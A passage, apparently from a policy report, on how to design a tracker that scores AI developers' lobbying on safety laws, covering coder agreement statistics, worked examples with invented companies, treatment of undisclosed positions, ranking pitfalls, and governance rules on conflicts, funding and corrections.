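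Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) equals 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and observed agreement is 0.86, so κ = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. This low figure is more accurate than the 86% raw agreement because the coders agreed on only three hostile letters, although each had found ten, and readers of a lobbying tracker most want to know about the hostile letters.

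For *Analysis of Speeches in Indian Parliamentary Debates* (2018), for example, two students labeled 1,201 speeches. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a speech expressed appreciation and 92% of the time on whether it called for action, but kappa was 0.88 for appreciation and only 0.46 for calls for action. The two judgments look about equally reliable by percentage agreement, but the second was far less reliable by kappa.

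On a five-point scale, some disagreements also matter more than others. A weighted kappa takes account of this by counting each disagreement as the square of the distance between the codes. If one coder gives 0 and the other +1, the disagreement counts as 1. If one gives −2 and the other +2, it counts as 16. The formula becomes

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

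A reasonable rule would be to publish no scores until the weighted kappa reaches 0.7 on a trial set of letters. If it falls short, the guide is probably too vague, and the tracker's staff should rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement and test the guide on new letters. They should also report kappa separately for conditional positions, where coders are most likely to disagree.

#### What software can and cannot do

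Conditional positions are also hard to classify with software. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used language models and data on lobbying networks to estimate the positions of about 12,000 interest groups on 42,000 federal bills. They began with four categories (support, oppose, amend and monitor), but merged "amend" and "monitor" into "engage" because the part of their system that relied on network data was very inaccurate on "amend".

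Grouping companies that ask for changes to a bill with those that only monitor it may be acceptable in a study of thousands of bills. An AI tracker has to separate them, because requests for changes to safety bills are what it most needs to record.

The study's accuracy figures are also higher than they would be on a typical set of letters. GPT-4 matched human labels 97% of the time, but the test used only the 391 items on which two of the researchers had independently agreed, which left out the hard ones. In a second test, GPT-4 matched 91% of 1,182 positions that the nonprofit MapLight had coded by hand, but MapLight records only support and opposition. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, but before relying on one, a tracker should test it on letters about which its human coders disagreed. Until then, software is best used to find documents and to give a third opinion.

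High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their codes are right. Two coders who both campaign for AI regulation may agree on everything and share the same blind spots. Ideally, one coder should be skeptical of the laws in question. If a skeptic and a supporter of those laws give a letter the same code, the company will find it hard to blame bias.

### An invented example: Company A

Company A lobbied on four state bills, each with one main duty. It asked a committee to start compulsory audits a year earlier (+2) and urged a governor to sign a bill on incident reporting (+2). It also issued short statements supporting a whistleblower bill (+1) and a bill on safety frameworks (+1). Its average code is 6/4 = 1.5, so its organization score is 25 × (1.5 + 2) = 87.5.

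Company A belongs to two associations. It sits on the board of one, which opposed every duty on the list. The other has a mixed record. Each association's weight is the strength of Company A's tie to it multiplied by the association's influence, as in LobbyMap's early formula.

| Association | Score | Strength of tie | Influence | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
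| Second | 50 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | | 68 | 1,000 |

The relationship score is 1,000/68 = 14.7. If the associations' share of the total, W, is 0.3, the total is 0.7 × 87.5 + 0.3 × 14.7 = 65.7.

Nothing in the evidence says that W should be 0.3, and the result depends heavily on it:

| W | Total | LobbyMap band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | A- |
| 0.1 | 80.2 | B+ |
| 0.3 | 65.7 | C+ |
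| 0.5 | 51.1 | D+ |
| 0.7 | 36.5 | E+ |
| 1 | 14.7 | F |

By LobbyMap's thresholds, Company A is a broad supporter of safety law if W is below 0.17 and an opponent if W is above 0.52. A reasonable person could set W high on the view that legislators listen mainly to large associations, or near zero on the view that a company should answer only for its own words.

Even with an agreed W, companies with different lobbying records can get the same total. Company B also gets 65.7, with a lukewarm 60 for its own lobbying and 79 for its associations. An investor seeking improvement would ask Company A to confront its association and Company B to speak up more in its own lobbying, but the total alone doesn't show which request fits which company.

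A company can also raise its total easily. If Company A left the first association, its relationship score would rise to 50 and its total to 76.3, enough to count as broad support, although the association would go on lobbying as before. An easier way would be to stay on the board and help found a small coalition that supports every duty on the list. With a score of 100, a tie of 10 and an influence of only 2, the coalition would lift the relationship score to 3,000/88 = 34.1 and the total to 71.5. A tracker can discourage this by showing each association's score beside the average.

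The total also leaves out whether Company A was open about its lobbying or consistent with its public statements. Suppose that it had promised to undergo yearly audits, which fits its request to the committee (+2), and had made a general promise to protect whistleblowers (+1). It had never said anything about laws on safety frameworks, so that code stays blank. But its website said that incident reporting should remain voluntary while its lobbyists were urging the governor to make it compulsory (−2). The average is 1/3, which gives a consistency score of 58.3. If it had also filled in nine of the 17 disclosure fields and part of four others for each bill, the tracker would publish this:

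| Score | Company A | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 65 | 11 of 17 points on each of four bills |
| Consistency | 58.3 | Three positions with a matching public statement |
| Support for safety law, direct | 87.5 | Four bills |
| Support for safety law, associations | 14.7 | Two associations, scoring 0 and 50 |

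## How few firms and hidden positions limit what a score can show

Company A was easy to score because it had taken a position on all four bills. Real developers leave more gaps, and xAI has almost no company positions on record. Wang and colleagues note that other scorecards of AI companies have the same difficulty, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside the companies. A tracker's designers can't remove the gaps, so they have to decide how to treat them, and that decision can affect a score more than the evidence does.

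### How to count silence

Company C, another invented developer, belongs to the same two associations as Company A, so its relationship score is also 14.7. It has published no position on any of the four bills, so it has no direct score. If the relationship score again makes up 0.3 of the total, Company C's result depends on what the tracker substitutes for the missing direct score.

| Treatment of silence | Direct score | Total | LobbyMap band |
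|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as opposition | 0 | 4.4 | F |
| Leave it out | None | 14.7 | F |
| Count it as neutral | 50 | 39.4 | E+ |
| Count it as support | 100 | 74.4 | B- |

Nobody would seriously propose the last row, but it shows the highest total that Company C's hidden positions could justify.

If silence is left out of the score, a silent company is scored only on its associations. A company whose associations scored 79 would get 79 without ever lobbying for a safety law, while Company A got 65.7 after supporting four. Counting silence as neutral assigns a company a position it never took, and adds almost 25 points to Company C's score. Counting it as opposition would be right for some companies and unfair to others. DeepSeek's silence may not be its own choice, since the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without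 approval.

A tracker should record why a company's position is missing before scoring it. The institute's July 2026 evidence sheet marks missing positions in three ways: "N/A" for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, "No public stance" for xAI on the same act, and an entirely blank policy entry for Z.ai. Readers can't tell whether these mean different things. Separate labels would help distinguish between a search that found nothing, a company that declined to answer, a law that doesn't apply to the company, and a written statement that the company did not lobby.

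Publishing the range of totals that the hidden positions allow is better than guessing the missing score. For Company C, that range is 4.4 to 74.4, which is nearly useless as a grade but accurate, and it narrows as positions become known. If Company C revealed its position on two of the four bills, the range would shrink from 70 points to 35. The drawback is that the company will quote the top of the range and its critics will quote the bottom.

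Another option is to cap the grade. A company with known positions on fewer than half of the listed bills might get no more than a C, however good those positions were. This would stop a company from earning an A with one friendly press release. It would do nothing about Company C, whose grade is already low under most of the rules, and it would limit a company's grade whether the company had quietly helped a bill or quietly fought it.

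By default, silence should lower only the disclosure score, because counting it in the other scores would mean guessing the company's position. Company C would get 0 for disclosure, 14.7 for its associations, and no score for consistency or direct support. A blank attracts less attention than an F, so the tracker should print beside the company's name the number of bills on which it found no position. It can add the range for readers who want a total.

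#### Why openness has to pay

Elm, another invented firm, supports three bills in general terms (+1 each) and opposes a fourth (−2). If it hides its opposition and the tracker leaves silence out of the average, its direct score is 75. If it publishes its opposition, its average code falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25 and its score to 56.3, a drop of almost 19 points. The risk of a leak doesn't change this calculation, because exposure would only lower Elm's score to the same 56.3 it would get by publishing.

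Companies would learn from this to stay silent on bills they oppose. The tracker would then record mostly statements of support, and its average scores could rise for years even if the lobbying didn't change.

A separate disclosure score gives Elm a reason to report its lobbying on the fourth bill. If its entries for the other three were complete, adding the fourth would raise its disclosure score from 75 to 100, which is more than the 19 points it would lose on support. But Elm may not care about disclosure if journalists report only the support score. The tracker can therefore reduce a company's disclosure score for the year to 0 if the company leaves out lobbying on a listed bill and the lobbying later comes to light. Elm would then risk 75 points on disclosure to protect 19 on support. This penalty will deter companies that lobby by letter more than those that lobby by phone, since phone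 calls seldom leak.

### What five companies can show

An obvious question for a tracker is whether the companies that disclose more also lobby more for safety laws. To test this, researchers could rank the five developers on disclosure, rank them again on support, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

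Five companies can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If disclosure and support were unrelated, every order would be equally likely. Only one order gives a correlation of 1 and one gives −1, so the probability of a perfect correlation in either direction is 2/120, or 1.7%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Now suppose two neighbors in the ranking swap places. The correlation is still 0.9, but it is no longer significant. Of the 120 possible orders, four give 0.9 and one gives a perfect match, while another five give equally strong negative correlations. The probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance is therefore 10/120, or 8.3%. With five companies, only a perfect match is significant, and even that wouldn't show that disclosure had changed anyone's lobbying.

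Adding companies would help. With the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, a correlation of about 0.7 would be enough. But the four extra companies are three Chinese developers and one French one, whose lobbying is the hardest to compare with the rest. Counting positions instead of companies doesn't solve the problem either. Five companies and six laws make 30 entries, but these aren't independent because one policy team is behind all of a company's entries.

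#### How one letter can reorder the table

If Elm hides its opposition to the fourth bill, it scores 75 and ranks ahead of two rivals with 70 and 60. If someone then leaks its letter opposing the bill, its score falls to 56.3 and it drops to third, even though its lobbying hasn't changed. A new bill could have the same effect, because each of four bills counts for a quarter of the score.

A tracker can test how much a score depends on any one bill by recalculating it with each bill left out in turn. Company A's score of 87.5 would vary only between 83.3 and 91.7, so leaving out any one bill would not change whether it counts as a supporter. If leaving out one bill would move a company across a threshold, the tracker should flag this next to the score.

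Ranks make small differences look large. In the July 2026 safety index, Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI, previously above it, fell from a D to an F. Meta's own grade improved only from D to D+.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the six companies that Stanford's index had assessed in all three of its editions. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Some of the change was real, since some companies had stopped publishing information they once disclosed. But the researchers had also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators with new ones and kept only nine unchanged, so the 2025 ranks are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A tracker that revises its list of safety duties should rescore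 the old evidence under the new list before it reports a trend.

Absolute standards avoid the worst of this. Under the Future of Life Institute's written grading scale, for example, a company's grade doesn't depend on how its rivals did, so all five developers could pass or all could fail. A ranking always puts some company first, even if every company fought every bill.

Ranking may also give companies little reason to do better than average. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle of the table. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. With absolute standards, though, scores of 74 and 75 can get different labels, so the tracker should print the score as well as the label.

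### Comparing companies that lobby differently

Google and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI, so a tracker should score only their positions on clauses that concern one of its listed duties. For example, a bill on children's online safety might require both age checks and reports of serious chatbot incidents. If Meta objected only to the age checks, its score for incident reporting should not change. If it opposed the bill without giving reasons, the tracker should mark the entry as uncertain. Engagement intensity should also count only lobbying on the listed duties, or Meta will look like the busiest lobbyist on AI safety because of its work on app stores and privacy.

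Companies also leave different kinds of evidence. InfluenceMap prefers sources that exist for every company it scores, and adapts its method when it expands to a region with different records. LobbyMap's sources include transcripts of investor calls, which Alphabet and Meta hold regularly, but OpenAI is still private. An AI tracker should base its comparisons on letters, testimony and public statements, which any developer can produce, and treat investor calls as extra evidence.

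#### When an executive speaks for the company

LobbyMap gives heavy weight to chief executives' statements, which makes sense for a carmaker whose chief executive sets the company's line. It makes less sense for xAI, because Elon Musk runs several companies and his post in favor of SB 1047 was personal. If a tracker coded that post as +1 and left out everything else, xAI's direct score would be 75, the same as Elm's for supporting three bills.

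Google has the opposite problem, because two of its prominent executives have different messages. Demis Hassabis regularly warns of extreme risks, but Sundar Pichai, who runs all of Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Under LobbyMap's rule, Pichai's words would count for Google, but not those of Hassabis, who runs one division.

The tracker can reasonably count an executive's statement as the company's position if the executive made it in testimony, in a company letter or on a company channel, or if the company later endorsed it. Other statements should appear on the company's profile without affecting its score for support. The tracker should also withhold the direct score of any company that has taken a position on fewer than half of the listed bills. Under this rule, xAI would have no direct score, which would reflect its record more accurately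 than a score of 75.

#### Developers that help to write standards

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek help draft technical standards, but a tracker can't score a company from a list of drafters because the list doesn't show whether the company tried to strengthen or weaken the standard.

*Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford review of five bodies that write climate and sustainability standards, found a similar gap outside China, at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO does not publish the names of the experts in its working groups. It argues that a finished standard reflects agreement among national bodies, so naming individuals would exaggerate their influence. The reviewers replied that outsiders still can't tell whether one industry dominated the first draft, which shapes everything after it.

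The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a short guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European expectations. Even so, it concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflected the rules they operate under rather than their own leadership on safety. A lobbying tracker would do better to profile these companies without scoring them. The profile could list each standard a company helped write, whether it is binding, and what changed between drafts. Those changes would at least show whether the text became stricter while the company was involved.

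The tracker should also separate European positions to some extent, and compare two companies only on laws that would apply to both. Mistral's chief executive has described the EU AI Act as far from ideal but in a "workable state". That is a position on a law Mistral has to follow, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's support for an audit law in Illinois.

### Who should run the tracker, and under what rules

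Few people know enough about frontier AI and legislation to do this work, and some of them will have worked for a developer, want to work for one, or share its donors. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the Stanford index, started a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The team disclosed this, stated that all the scores were final by then, and had another author review Klyman's contributions. Those are good safeguards, but the disclosure doesn't give the date when Klyman and Google began discussing the job, which is when a conflict of interest can start. A tracker should bar its analysts from scoring any company they are talking to about a job, hold shares in, or have worked for in the past two years.

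Research tools can create a similar problem. The AI agent that helped Wan and colleagues find evidence ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the companies it investigated. The researchers checked everything the agent found, which is the right precaution.

Shared causes are harder to deal with than shared employers, because people who care enough about AI safety to build a tracker usually have views on the laws. The Future of Life Institute's campaigning already gives companies an easy way to dismiss its grades. McGivern and colleagues suggest that committees overseeing standards could be half insiders and half independent outsiders. For an AI tracker, the outside half should include at least one person who thinks some of the listed duties are bad policy.

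#### Funding

All five bodies in the Oxford review separate fundraising from technical work, but the separation can fail in practice. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for measuring emissions, has a Donor Council that is barred from dealing directly with its technical groups. Yet the consultancy EY sits on that council and is also listed as a facilitator of the group on forest carbon. EY appears to have written the memo that summarized the group's discussions for the board that approves standards. Whoever writes the summary can influence the decision without a vote, so a tracker's donors should not draft, edit or summarize anything that its analysts use.

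The tracker should take no money from the developers, their executives or their associations, even though funding from the companies is steady. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, now gets most of its income from fees for those checks. McGivern and colleagues point out that many small fees can protect a body from pressure by a few large donors, but also give it a reason to keep its standards easy enough to attract customers. A tracker of five developers could not have many small customers, and if each paid a fifth of the budget, any of them could cause a crisis by leaving.

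The tracker should also publish each donor's name, the amount given, and any conditions attached. Only two of the five bodies in the review disclose how much individual donors give, and one of them does so for only part of its income. Capping each donor at perhaps a fifth of the budget would limit dependence on any one of them. These rules cost money to follow, and the Oxford reviewers found that funders don't always think governance is worth paying for. A new tracker may have to start with the cheap rules, such as the donor list and the ban on company money.

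#### Right of reply

Wan and colleagues had two researchers score every item separately, and the two agreed on 89.4% of items. The team then sent all the companies their draft scores, including companies that had refused to take part, and gave them a week for a first response. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. Scorers can therefore agree with each other and still lack information that the company has.

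Replies also push scores in the company's favor, since a company will correct an error that hurts it and may keep quiet about one that helps. A lobbying tracker can balance this by also sending each draft entry to the bill's sponsor, who knows what the company asked for and has less reason to flatter it, though sponsors will want to defend their bills. Both should get two weeks to reply. The tracker should change a code only if someone supplies a document or statement that it can publish, and it should print all replies in full. Three of the bodies in the Oxford review publish the comment letters they receive. SBTi publishes summaries, which makes it harder to trace how a particular comment affected the result.

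Analysts need the same protection as companies. A member of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's forest carbon group filed a formal complaint questioning the expertise and impartiality of scientists in the group. According to press reports cited by McGivern and colleagues, the scientists were not told about the complaint or allowed to respond while it was being considered. If a developer accuses one of the tracker's analysts of bias, the analyst should see the complaint and answer it before anyone rules on it.

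#### Corrections and archived evidence

Companies should be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. SBTi's new appeals committee includes outside experts, though the Oxford reviewers wanted its policy to explain when a technical decision could be overturned. A tracker should publish a log of every correction, with the old and new scores, the reason and the date.

If a letter leaked in 2027 shows that a company opposed a safety bill in 2025, the tracker should correct the 2025 score and keep the original score visible. Entering the letter under 2027 would make it look as though the company had just turned against safety laws.

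The tracker can't work if its evidence disappears. For each item, LobbyMap stores a time-stamped copy of the source, the link and the exact passage its analysts scored. It had archived more than 150,000 items by January 2024. An AI tracker would need far fewer, and it could deposit a second copy with an independent library so companies can check that nobody has altered the first. Leaked documents may contain personal details that the tracker has to black out before publication. It should keep the full version for the appeals committee, which can't judge a disputed passage without the text around it.
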